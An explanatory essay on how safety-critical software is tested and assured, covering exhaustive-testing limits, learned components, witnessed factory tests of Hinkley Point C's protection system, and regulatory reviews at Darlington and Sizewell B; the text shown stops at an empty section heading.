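# Testing Safety-Critical Software: Witnessed Trials, the Limits of Exhaustive Testing, and Assurance for Learned Systems

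## How safety-critical software is tested, and why not every input can be tried

Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. Examples include programs that shut down a nuclear reactor when it gets too hot, keep an airliner steady, or control a car's brakes. The makers test the software in stages before it goes into service, and a customer or regulator may send someone to watch the more important tests. A regulator uses the results, along with other evidence, to decide whether the system may operate.

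In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries treat it as widely accepted that a safety assessment must cover how people specified, designed and wrote the software, as well as tests of the finished code. One reason is that most programs can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Software learned from data is harder still to test because often nobody has written down what the right output would be.

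### Verification, validation and the stages of testing

Verification means checking that the software meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system serve the real need. For example, the specification for a lift in a block of flats might require the car to stop within 10 millimetres of each floor, which testers can verify with a ruler at every landing. Validation would include checking that someone in a wheelchair can get in before the doors close. A lift can pass verification but fail validation if nobody specified how long the doors stay open.

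Omissions of this kind are common. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, points out that clients leave out expectations they did not think to mention, and some they do not know they hold. A program can therefore conform perfectly to its specification and still be unfit for its purpose. (Nuclear engineers also use "validation" in a narrower sense, for the final tests of the complete hardware and software against its requirements.)

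Testing starts with units, the small modules that make up the program. A tester feeds one module a set of inputs and compares its outputs with values worked out beforehand. Finding a wrong formula takes the least work at this stage. Testing modules separately cannot reveal a mismatch between them, such as when one reports the weight in the lift car in kilograms and the other treats it as pounds.

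In integration testing, engineers look for that sort of fault by joining the modules, and then joining the software to its hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends in its 2016 guide to reactor instrumentation and control that integration should cover every interface between components, along with timing and the handling of out-of-range values. Careful work on each part may not prevent faults at the interfaces. Shaw recalls a 1995 project in which Garlan and colleagues assembled a system from components that their makers had designed for reuse and had tried in good faith to document. The message formats did not match, and several components were each written to run the program's main loop.

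The next step is the factory acceptance test, a formal test of the finished system at the supplier's premises before delivery. Because the plant is elsewhere, engineers feed the system simulated signals. They can test how it handles start-up, changes of operating mode, recovery from a power cut and simulated accidents, most of which would be dangerous or impossible to stage on the real plant. The simulator is the weak point of this test. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that engineers may make wrong assumptions about a connected device and so simulate it incorrectly, and it requires them to justify every simulated input.

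After delivery, a site acceptance test checks that the system still works where it will be used. The IAEA wants equipment checked for transport damage, either by inspection on receipt or by testing during commissioning. Commissioning then connects the system to the real plant step by step. At a reactor, the sequence runs from pre-operational tests through cold and hot performance tests to fuel loading, the first chain reaction and low-power running. Engineers also run the complete system on site for an extended period, during routine maintenance, and log any faults. Commissioning can expose a miswired sensor or a pump that responds more slowly than its data sheet specifies, but it cannot include a real accident. For example, an installer can test a lift with weights, but not in a real building fire.

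All these results apply only to the version of the software that was tested, so the IAEA recommends that the validated software be identical to the software used in operation. Shaw describes an expensive failure that occurred when the two differed. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them in hospitals, banks and airlines. By her account, the company's first analysis was essentially that it had validated the code in February and had released only data the night before.

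### Criteria, witnesses and the case for safety

A test proves little if the people running it can decide afterwards what counts as success. An acceptance criterion is a pass-or-fail threshold that they set before the test. For example, a lift might have to stop within 10 millimetres of the floor on all 100 test journeys. The task force requires the validation plan to state the acceptance criteria and the expected results.

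A tester needs a test oracle, which is any source that gives the correct output for a test. For a pocket calculator, it can be a second calculator, and for the lift, it is the button the passenger pressed. Even with a good oracle, a correct output can have the wrong cause. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a review of security evaluations under the international Common Criteria standard, describes testing whether a device refuses a wrong password. The recorded network traffic contains an encrypted exchange and a closed connection. This establishes that the device refused, but not why, so part of the evidence is the evaluator's own notes.

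Customers and regulators attend selected test steps. A witness point is a step that an outside party is invited to watch but that can proceed without them. For example, the installer tells the owner of the flats when the overload test will take place, and goes ahead if the owner does not turn up. At a hold point, work must stop until an outside party releases it, as when no resident may ride until an inspector has signed. UKNNL's *Contract Quality Requirements for Quality Grades 01 and 02* (2026), which sets out the British national nuclear laboratory's terms for suppliers, assigns separate codes to hold points, witnessed steps, reviews of records and general surveillance, and distinguishes witnessing every item from witnessing a stated percentage. The engineering company Danieli Corus lets a supplier pass a hold point only with a written waiver. At a licensed nuclear site in Britain, the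 Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can itself impose a hold point, which it lifts only by issuing a formal consent.

A witness sees only what the test contains, so it matters who wrote it. Testers are independent if they did not do the work they are checking, just as driving instructors do not examine their own pupils. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires this independence of inspectors, and the task force requires it of those who verify and validate safety software. The task force reasons that a designer who misreads a requirement will probably misread it the same way when writing the test, which will then miss the error. It also wants significant exchanges between testers and designers put in writing, and it allows testers to report anomalies but not to recommend design changes.

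Testers vary in how independent they are of the vendor. Under the Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory does the testing and a national body reviews it, but the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Economists cited by Patel blame this arrangement for weak evaluations. Patel also stresses that the resulting certificate is narrow, since it covers one product version in one configuration, and the product's most-used features may fall outside what the evaluators examined.

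How much checking a system needs depends on the consequences of its failure. A safety integrity level is one of four grades, each corresponding to a range of probabilities that the system will perform its safety function when it should. A lift's emergency brake should have a higher grade than its floor display. For protection systems, which are idle most of the time, engineers usually express the target as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. The IAEA suggests that, without special justification, no one should claim better than about one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands for a single well-made system.

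An operational profile describes how likely different inputs are in real use. In a block of flats, most lift journeys start or end at the ground floor, so a tester who wants to estimate how often the lift will fail in service should draw test journeys in the same proportions as real ones. An operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The notice in the lift that gives a maximum load and forbids use during a fire is a rough version of one.

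A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the lift, one claim might be that the car cannot fall. The argument would be that any one of its ropes can carry the full load and that a brake grips the rails if they all break. The evidence would be the rope certificates and the record of the brake test. The task force uses the term "safety demonstration" for much the same thing, and requires the operator and the regulator to agree on a plan for it at the start of a project. The plan must consider evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. The demonstration must also include failed tests and other evidence against a claim.

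### The arithmetic of exhaustive testing

A system's input space is the set of all inputs, or sequences of inputs, that it could receive. Exhaustive testing means running the system on every member of that set and checking each output. This works when the set is small, and it amounts to a proof. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all leaves no bugs to find. A routine that takes a single 8-bit number has 256 possible inputs, which a computer can run through almost instantly.

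Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which, so every one had to be right. His well-known conclusion was that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The same sentence appears in his short working paper *Structured programming*, from August 1969, which is also the date he gave the first version of the *Notes*.

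Faster machines have raised the limit on exhaustive testing but not removed it. At a billion tests a second, Dijkstra's multiplier would take about seven months. Two 32-bit inputs, an ordinary size today, give 2^64 cases, or roughly 18 billion billion, which would take about 585 years at the same speed. A million machines working in parallel would finish in about five hours, so a large enough budget could cover this case. With a third 32-bit input, the same million machines would need about 2.5 million years.

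The number of possible inputs is far larger for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image-recognition software, holds 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel. At 8 bits a channel, each number can take 256 values, which gives about 10^362,507 possible images. Nearly all of these are meaningless speckle that no camera would produce. Excluding them does not help much, because the remainder is still enormous and nobody can say exactly which images belong in it.

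These counts also apply only to programs whose output depends on the current input alone. Many programs have internal state, which means they store information about earlier inputs that affects later outputs. A lift controller, for example, has to keep track of which buttons people have pressed and which way the car is travelling. The tester then has to try sequences of inputs. If a program reads one 8-bit sensor and its output depends on the last ten readings, the 256 cases become 256^10, which would take about 38 million years to test at a billion a second.

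Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components has a probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of about p^N. With a hundred components at 99% each, that comes to 37%. He concluded that nobody could convincingly establish a program's correctness by treating it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, so the checker has to use its internal structure.

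### Testing by groups of inputs

Engineers in other fields rarely face this problem, because most physical things behave smoothly. If a steel beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold five. The task force states that software testers cannot interpolate between two results or extrapolate beyond them, so they have to justify the amount of testing they do. A single mistyped character can make the output wrong for one input value and leave it correct for the values on either side.

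Testers instead sort the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat in the same way, and try a few members of each. Suppose the lift must refuse to move when the load exceeds 630 kilograms, and its sensor reports whole kilograms from 0 to 2,000. Readings from 0 to 630 form one class, and readings from 631 to 2,000 form another. Readings outside the sensor's range, which indicate a fault, form a third. The tester might pick 300, 900 and −5.

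The tester also tries boundary values, the inputs on either side of each dividing line, because programmers often make mistakes there. If a programmer writes "less than 630" instead of "630 or less", the lift responds correctly at 300 and 900 but wrongly rejects exactly 630. A few tests chosen this way can replace thousands. The task force requires tests across the range of every input variable and around every boundary and discontinuity.

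The method assumes that the code treats all members of a class alike. Suppose the programmer stored the weight in ten bits, which can hold no number above 1,023, so the count starts again from zero at 1,024. A load of 1,100 kilograms then registers as 76, and the overloaded lift sets off. Tests at 300, 630, 631 and 900 kilograms all pass, as does a test at the top of the range, because 2,000 registers as 976 and the lift correctly stays put. These obvious tests all miss the dangerous loads, which run from 1,024 to 1,654 kilograms.

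A reviewer who reads the program can find this fault in minutes by noticing the ten-bit variable and recognizing that 1,024 is a boundary too. Conventional software is testable in practice largely because people can read it and check that their classes match its branches. They can also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's internal structure the tests have exercised.

### Learned components

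Engineers fit a learned component's behaviour to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. The usual kind is a neural network, which *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes as a mathematical function from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. Developers start with examples that each pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "stop sign". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs mostly match those answers.

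The calculation is simple. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually with a constant, and passes each sum through a fixed non-linear step, which in many networks replaces negative values with zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give a toy example with two inputs and two outputs. It turns the inputs 1 and 0 into the outputs 4 and −9, and chooses the first label because the first output is larger. Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, but the weights are only numbers, such as 3, 2 and −1 in this example, and a reviewer cannot compare them with a requirement. A practical image network has millions of them.

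Grouping inputs therefore loses its justification. A person would naturally group pictures of a red traffic light together, but the network has no branch that handles all such pictures alike. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person may not notice, can change its output. The network also contains no equivalent of the ten-bit variable for a reviewer to spot.

Often there is no full specification either. The lift's overload rule fits in one sentence, but nobody has managed to define in terms of pixels what makes something a stop sign in rain, at dusk or half hidden by a branch. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a real road sign from Alaska to show how hard the task is to specify. Developers turn to learning in large part because they cannot write the rule. The oracle is then a set of human labels, which covers only the labelled pictures.

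The task force maintains that its positions still apply to machine learning in nuclear plants. Some are easy to apply. Testers can work separately from the developers and set the expected answer for each test image in advance. Tracing every test to a specific requirement is much harder when the requirement is only "recognise stop signs". Shaw argues that generative AI, which produces text or images, has a statistical basis, so any assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. Random testing of conventional software also gives only probabilistic assurance, but reviewers can read that software's code as well.

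## The witnessed factory test of Hinkley Point C's reactor protection system

Hinkley Point C is a nuclear power station that the French utility EDF is building in Somerset, England. Its protection system is a set of computers that shuts a reactor down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a safe limit. The supplier, Framatome, has tested the system in stages over several years. British inspectors examined the testing in 2021, 2023 and 2024 and published a summary each time.

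### The system and the people who test it

AREVA NP (now Framatome) and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the reactor design, describes what the protection system has to do. The system stops the chain reaction by dropping the control rods into the core, shuts down the turbine, and then starts the equipment that keeps the fuel cool, such as the emergency feedwater system.

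Four channels do this work in separate parts of the plant. If one is out of service for maintenance and another fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down. Spare channels protect well against a broken circuit board or a fire in one room but poorly against a software mistake that all four share, which is one reason the factory tests matter so much.

Engineers write little of the plant-specific code by hand. According to AREVA NP and EDF, the engineers draw diagrams that connect previously tested blocks, and a tool turns the diagrams into code. People mostly check whether the diagrams match what the plant's process engineers asked for.

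Testing starts in a simulator on an ordinary computer, where an engineer can enter a steadily rising pressure, for example, and record the response. The team then tests the real cabinets, then several systems connected together, and finally the installed system with the plant. Under the plan, engineers can count the simulator results and run fewer tests on the cabinets, so someone who watches only the cabinet tests sees only part of the evidence.

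*Hinkley Point nearing a milestone in verification and validation of safety I&C*, an account by CORYS, a simulation company working for Framatome, reports that the station's safety control software involves about 50 controllers and more than 60,000 pages of documentation. The CORYS team grew from five people in 2021 to fourteen in 2023. Some of its checks were entirely manual, such as making sure that no pages were missing from documents several hundred pages long.

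Framatome builds and tests the protection system. NNB GenCo, the EDF-led company that holds the site licence, is responsible for safety and must act as an "intelligent customer", which means knowing enough to specify the work and judge whether the supplier has done it properly. The regulator, ONR, checks whether NNB GenCo is meeting its licence conditions. So watching the tests is mainly the licensee's job, and ONR's inspectors mostly examine whether the people, procedures and records are good enough to make the results credible.

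### Procedures, records and tickets

A test procedure sets out the equipment, the steps and the expected results. Suppose one step is to raise the simulated pressure past its limit, and the expected result is a shutdown signal within half a second. Before the test, someone other than the procedure's writer checks it and signs it, which fixes the half-second as the acceptance criterion.

The test record is what the tester writes down during the run. If the signal takes 0.7 seconds, the tester enters 0.7, marks the step as failed and opens a ticket, a numbered entry in a log of anomalies. Engineers then look for the cause, which may be a fault in the software, a badly simulated signal or a mistake in the procedure. They correct it, repeat the test and close the ticket.

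The record has to include the ticket's number. Without it, a reviewer who finds a failed step two years later cannot tell whether anyone repaired the fault, and one who starts from the ticket cannot tell which test exposed it.

### The inspections of 2021, 2023 and 2024

ONR's *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) describes an inspection that took place by teleconference that November and covered a sample of the work. Pandemic travel restrictions had also prevented NNB GenCo from watching any of the tests. By then the company had reduced the purpose of testing version 1 of the software to "debugging", and it planned not to base any safety claim on the results. ONR assessed the tests anyway, because the faults they exposed would shape version 2.

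The inspector found that the written arrangements were good but that the testers had not always followed them. Test procedures lacked signatures, and records were incomplete and did not always identify the tickets for the anomalies. The inspector judged that these failings undermined the test findings. ONR rated the licence conditions on safety documentation and management systems amber, meaning that it sought improvement. It rated the condition on staff qualifications green, meaning no formal action.

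The missing witness did not cause the amber ratings. ONR accepted that NNB GenCo had kept satisfactory oversight through regular communication with Framatome. Because NNB GenCo's own review had found broadly the same weaknesses, ONR recorded them as a level 4 issue, its least serious grade, instead of level 3. It required the company to fix them before the factory tests of version 2.

ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2023) covers a visit that May to check the preparations for those tests. The inspector concluded that NNB GenCo and Framatome had applied the lessons of version 1, and rated all three conditions green. The one remaining gap was that the company was approving and controlling test procedures through a process that its management system did not yet include. It promised to add the process and arrange an independent audit.

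In March 2024 ONR inspected the ongoing functional testing of version 2 at Framatome's test bay in Erlangen, Germany. This version was effectively the software that Framatome would deliver to the site. The inspector sampled the test team's qualifications, the links from requirements to tests, the preparation of procedures, the control of the test bay's configuration, and some results. ONR again rated all three conditions green. The inspector asked for minor improvements to the work instruction for managing test procedures, and for a clearer trail from each reviewer's comment to the revised procedure.

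The green ratings mean that ONR trusted the way Framatome and NNB GenCo were producing the test results, not that the software had passed. Testing had not finished, and the inspector planned to look at the completed records afterwards.

### From factory to site

Once the equipment reaches the site, engineers have to decide what to test again. They can use a traceability matrix, a table that lists each requirement beside the tests that cover it. If the matrix shows that the factory tested only part of a function, the site team knows to test the rest.

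The published example, ONR's *Hinkley Point C*, records an inspection in November 2025. It covers cabinets built on a Siemens platform for the electrical and turbine side of the plant, rather than the protection system. They were the first control cabinets to go into service on the site. In May 2024 ONR had found significant shortfalls because nobody could clearly trace the safety requirements through to the commissioning procedures. It raised a level 3 issue, which is more serious than the 2021 issue about the protection system.

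By the November inspection, NNB GenCo had a matrix that included how far the factory tests had covered each requirement. ONR rated the work green and closed the issue. The company also keeps a separate analysis note for the Siemens-based systems, but it told ONR that the matrix would replace the note for the central control systems that Framatome supplies. An error in the matrix could do more harm for the Framatome systems, because the site team would have no separate note that might reveal it. If the matrix wrongly shows a function as fully tested, the team may skip the missing test.

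Changes made after the factory tests can also make the evidence out of date. The CORYS engineer interviewed about the project expects specifications to keep changing until the reactor starts, and points out that replacing even a circuit board or a cable can affect the control system. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) covers a June inspection of how NNB GenCo identifies, tracks and carries out design changes during installation and commissioning. ONR rated this inspection green too.

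### What a witness can check

A witness should first confirm which version of the software is under test. The label on the cabinet door may be wrong, because the software may have changed since the label was written. The witness can compare the checksum of the installed software with that of the approved version. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

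The same goes for the files that drive the test. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024) reports on a September inspection of the station's back-up safety system, which performs its safety functions without computers and would take over if the computerised systems all failed. The inspector noted a problem with the tool that generated checksums for the test scenarios and reports. The supplier, TechnicAtome, might therefore have struggled to prove later which scenario had produced which result. ONR rated the inspection green, but wanted the problem solved before the final test campaign.

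The witness can next check that the cables, simulated sensors and settings match the drawings, and that nobody has left a temporary bypass in place. The witness also checks that the test procedure is signed and is the right revision, then watches whether the testers follow its steps in order. The 2021 campaign fell short on procedure.

The witness should also see the raw result, which in the pressure example is the 0.7 seconds on the instrument, before anyone records it as "pass" or "fail" in a report. Deviations need the most attention because testers short of time may rerun a failed step until it works and record only the last attempt, or blame the simulator without investigating. A witness who has seen the failure can insist on a ticket.

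Witnessing does not add a test that nobody planned. A witness could have watched all the obvious tests of the lift controller that stored weights in ten bits, checked every signature and honestly certified every result, and the lift would still have moved off with a dangerous load. A witness also can't correct a wrong expected result unless they know the right one.

Someone has to look for missing tests before the test day. British regulators expect a two-part argument for reactor software, and ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) calls for an independent assessment of the whole test programme as part of it. Testers can also look outside the specification for ideas. The CORYS engineer, for example, first watches groups of control rods move in a simulator to decide what most needs testing.

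### A rule that makes witnessing compulsory

ONR could accept a factory test that the licensee had not watched. The rules for ships are stricter on this point. Classification societies set technical rules for ships and certify that ships meet them. Their inspectors are called surveyors. The societies' international association, IACS, publishes a common requirement for shipboard software, UR E22.

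IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), which is revision 3 of UR E22, sorts systems by what could happen if they failed.

| Category | Effect of a failure | Examples | Tests a surveyor must witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No danger to people, the ship or the environment | Fuel monitoring, entertainment | None |
| II | Could eventually lead to danger | Fuel oil treatment, machinery alarms | Factory test, test on board, test of all the systems together |
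| III | Could immediately lead to danger or catastrophe | Steering, propulsion control, electric power | The same three tests |

Revision 3 of UR E22 dates from June 2023 and applies to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024. It still appears to be current. The Polish Register of Shipping's *Computer Based Systems* (2024) is based on it, and the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *Requirements of IMO and IACS which enter into force* lists several new electrical requirements due after 1 July 2026 but no new revision of UR E22.

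The on-board test checks one system once it is installed and connected to the ship's real machinery. The combined test checks how the systems affect one another, including how the others respond when one fails. For every factory and on-board test, the report has to give a pass or fail for each case and list the software versions installed at the time. Surveyors also check later software changes, usually at the ship's annual survey.

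The societies must approve each test programme before the test takes place, so a surveyor who notices that a test is missing can ask for it to be added. This power is more useful than attendance alone, although it still depends on the surveyor thinking of the test.

IACS only requires the factory test to cover a "representative selection" of the tests that the supplier has already run internally, and acknowledges that for complex systems the difference between the selection and the full set may be large. The surveyor can ask for the internal test report but did not witness those tests. A classification society may also agree to an alternative certification scheme under which a surveyor need not attend every test.

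### Does sampling or remote witnessing weaken the evidence?

The objection to sampling is that an inspector who reads 60 records out of 1,000 learns nothing directly about the other 940. How much this matters depends on how common the mistake is. Suppose a careless team leaves the ticket number off one record in 20. A random sample of 20 records has a 64% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. But if only one record in the 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it.

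Sampling is therefore a good way to find bad habits, but it can easily miss a single bad result. The usual reply is that the supplier and the licensee should check all the records, and the inspector samples them to see whether those checks work. This seems right to me, but it makes the regulator's confidence depend on the licensee's diligence.

ONR had some reason for that confidence at Hinkley Point C, where the licensee's own review had already found the problems of 2021.

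Remote witnessing raises a different worry, because someone at the other end chooses where to point the camera. The practice spread during the pandemic. Framatome (2022) announced that experts in Britain had used its video system to inspect a large component for Hinkley Point C at its plant in Saint-Marcel, France, and had kept to the schedule. IACS (2023) reported a new requirement meant to ensure that remote ship surveys give the same level of assurance as a surveyor on board. Neither the kept schedule nor the stated aim shows how much a remote inspector misses. A better test would be to compare the findings of two inspectors examining the same trial, one on site and one by video.

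Software is easier to witness remotely than most things because much of the evidence is already digital. A remote witness can choose which steps to run, ask the tester to calculate the checksum on a shared screen, and take a copy of the raw log before the call ends. The 2021 inspection was remote and based on a sample, yet it found enough problems for two amber ratings. But its main findings concerned signatures and records, which are easy to check from a distance. A misplaced cable behind a cabinet, or a failed run an hour before the call, would have been much harder to spot.

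One remedy is to station some of the customer's staff at the supplier's premises. NNB GenCo and EDF staff worked alongside the supplier's team at TechnicAtome, an arrangement ONR singled out as good practice in September 2024. Staff who are there every day can see failed runs that happen outside the witnessed tests.

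## What regulators asked for beyond testing at Darlington and Sizewell B

The British inspectors at Hinkley Point C followed an approach that regulators had developed on earlier reactors with computerised shutdown systems. At Darlington in Ontario, the Canadian regulator would not license the shutdown software based on its tests alone. It made the owner summarise each subprogram's behaviour in tables and compare those tables with tables of the requirements. At Sizewell B in Suffolk a few years later, the British regulator asked for several kinds of evidence besides testing.

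### Why testing did not settle the matter at Darlington

Darlington has two separate systems whose only job is to shut down the reactor. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes them as the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to run on software. They were designed differently to make it less likely that both would contain the same mistake. Kelly worked on the project for the owner, Ontario Hydro, and gives the software's size as 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal in *Parnas Tables*, a talk based on that work.

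Ontario Hydro had already written the software and tested it extensively when the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised its concerns in 1987. According to Kelly, the board accepted that the software worked but doubted that it was properly engineered. Many design documents did not exist. There was also no agreed standard for safety-critical software.

Asmis, who ran the board's division for safety-critical software, explains the board's reasoning in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. The board was familiar with proof tests, such as pressurising a reactor's containment building to 1.15 times its design load. Passing such a test also shows that the building can withstand every lower pressure. Software tests don't support similar conclusions about untested cases, so Asmis calls them "purely anecdotal".

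Spare channels running the same program did not solve the problem, for the same reason as at Hinkley Point C. Asmis adds that even programmers who work separately tend to make related mistakes, which weakens the case for relying on two different programs.

Ontario Hydro had also analysed the software using a method developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, but this did not satisfy the board. The board hired the computer scientist David Parnas to advise on what would be sufficient.

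### Comparing the code with the requirements

Parnas's method started with a precise statement of what each shutdown system should do. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, compiled it from the existing documents and their engineers' knowledge. They wrote it as tables that gave the required output for each condition on the inputs.

A second team worked from the code. For every subprogram, its analysts produced a program function table, eliminating intermediate variables so that the table gave the outputs only in terms of the inputs and any values stored from earlier runs. For example, if a program subtracts 5 from a raw reading to get a corrected reading, then doubles that to get the output, the table gives the output as twice the raw reading, minus 10.

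A third team, independent of the people who had written the code tables, compared the two sets. Where the mathematics differed, the analysts had to find out whether the program would behave differently. Finally, the owner and the designer presented the results to the board's representatives in a walkthrough chaired by an independent consultant.

One of the routines in Kelly's talk calculates average reactor power from groups of three detectors. It ignores any reading outside set limits and averages the rest, but uses a default value if no reading is valid or if the sum of the valid readings is implausible. The table below simplifies the routine by leaving out the scaling factors. The last column shows an invented requirement that each average use at least two valid readings.

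| Valid readings | Sum of valid readings | Output of the code | Required output (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Default | Default |
| 1 | Within limits | The single reading | **Default** |
| 2 or 3 | Within limits | Sum ÷ number of valid readings | Sum ÷ number of valid readings |
| 1, 2 or 3 | Outside limits | Default | Default |

The columns disagree in the second row. If two detectors break and the third reads 60, the code reports 60 when it should report the default. A tester would find this only by thinking of a double detector failure, but a reviewer comparing the columns cannot easily miss it. Each row also covers every number that meets its conditions, so the comparison has none of the gaps between test points that worried Asmis. The rows together cover every possible case once, and Wassyng and colleagues recommend tables partly because they make this easy to check.

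The real routine was harder to analyse than the table suggests. It handles one detector per run and stores the partial sums between runs, so its output depends on earlier runs. Kelly counts 34 executable lines in it, and its tables would fill about 21 pages. The complete set of tables filled 24 two-inch binders.

### What the comparison cost and what it missed

The analysts did nearly all of this by hand. Parnas had recommended that inspectors have quiet time to think, regular breaks, and open discussion of their results, but Kelly remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, with few discussions, while spreadsheets passed from one computer to another. Tired people make mistakes in mathematics, which is a reason to treat the comparison as strong evidence rather than proof.

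Ontario Hydro agreed to the work reluctantly, since nobody knew whether it would succeed. Kelly estimates that it cost about 18 million Canadian dollars. Interest on the money borrowed to build the station was about 1.8 million dollars a day, so the work cost about as much as a ten-day delay.

According to Kelly, Ontario Hydro eventually spent more than 30 million dollars with no increase in safety, and the method ignored the compiler, the timing and the computer's arithmetic. Ignoring the arithmetic could hide a fault. In the lift controller that stored weights in ten bits, a table that treated the weight as an ordinary number would match the requirement. The analysts would catch the fault only if they included the ten-bit limit.

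The complaint about safety is less convincing. If the software was already safe, no inspection could have made it safer, but in 1987 the board had no good way to know whether it was safe. Kelly accepts part of this and concludes that developers must demonstrate correctness as well as achieve it.

The board checked some software less rigorously than the rest. According to Asmis, it used only testing to check the tools that turned the source code into machine code, because they had a good record in service. It also didn't require a formal inspection of the system that controls the reactor day to day, because that would have taken too much work.

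### A conditional licence and a redesign

In 1990 the board granted a provisional licence for a fixed number of years. It was satisfied that the shutdown systems would work safely, but it allowed no changes to them and ordered Ontario Hydro to redesign the software.

The reason was that the original software was hard to maintain. Every plant eventually needs changes, such as a new sensor or a different trip limit. Nobody could easily show that a small change to the software had no effect elsewhere in it, so each change might have required repeating the whole comparison.

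For the redesign, the engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start. They could then check the design against the requirements and the code against the design. Each of these checks was a much smaller job than checking finished code against requirements. They also listed the changes they expected and confined each to a single module. For some constants they verified a range of values, so that someone could later change a constant within its range without repeating the proof.

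The regulator checked the redesigned software differently. Its staff waited until development had finished, then chose one slice of the system and had the developers walk them through it. This way, the developers could not prepare one part especially well and neglect the rest.

Wassyng and colleagues think a slice is enough if the regulator already trusts the people and the process. The same reasoning supports sampling test records at Hinkley Point C, and it has the same limit. A slice may reveal a sloppy process but can easily miss a single mistake elsewhere.

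They view the whole approach favourably, but they are also close to it, since Wassyng co-wrote an earlier paper by members of the original verification team. The advice to choose the slice late, however, does not depend on the rest of the method, and a regulator could apply it to almost any product.

### The evidence for Sizewell B

Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, shows that Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (whose work ONR later took over) had met regulators from Canada, France and the United States for several years to discuss computerised safety systems. Sizewell B was the first British reactor to have a computerised system as its main protection. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), this primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones.

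The target for the primary system was a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3, or one failure in 1,000 demands. Invented figures show why this could be enough. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years, a primary system that meets the target would fail to deal with it about once in 10 million years. If a fault occurs every year, the same system would fail about once in 1,000 years, which is far too often. With a secondary system of the same reliability, both would fail on the same fault only about once in a million years, as long as they fail independently.

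Hansard (1990) records that the inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, load fuel until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system, including the software. In another Hansard answer, a minister said the inspectorate was looking for excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards.

The independent assessment included static analysis, which examines code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work, which, as at Darlington, took place after the programmers had written the code. The analysts used MALPAS, a set of programs that can derive a routine's outputs from its inputs along each path through the code and compare them with a mathematical specification. This automates much of what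 Darlington's analysts had done by hand. Modern Power Systems reports that engineers later planned to use the same tool for Hinkley Point C.

Static analysis of the source code cannot detect errors that the compiler might introduce when it translates the code for the machine. *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents*, by Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric, describes a largely automatic way to check for such errors by comparing the source code with the binary code in the memory chips. The British team therefore examined the compiler's translation, which the Canadian board had covered only by testing.

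The other main addition was dynamic testing, or running the system on simulated plant signals. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests planned for the second half of that year. Engineers would run a representative set of the protection equipment on a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates.

### Doubts about the length of the program

The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that government advisers expected software this complex to contain undetected design faults, and worried that the secondary system did not cover every type of fault. The inspectorate had asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending that system.

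In January 1993 the British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter. According to *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993), the society considered it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The program had about five times as much code as Darlington's two systems combined. The society also pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric replied that its overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

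According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate found that it was already addressing the safety issues the letter raised, and the operator, Nuclear Electric, saw no need to change the primary system.

Both sides were partly right. A target of 10^-3 allows for some software faults, provided they rarely cause a failure. But the secondary system did not cover every reactor fault, and for those it did not cover, the operator still had to show that the software met its target.

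In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a group of government advisers (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases should not rely on more. They also rejected claims of very high reliability that assume two different programs fail independently. This supports the decision to build Sizewell B's secondary system without computers.

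### How many tests without a failure?

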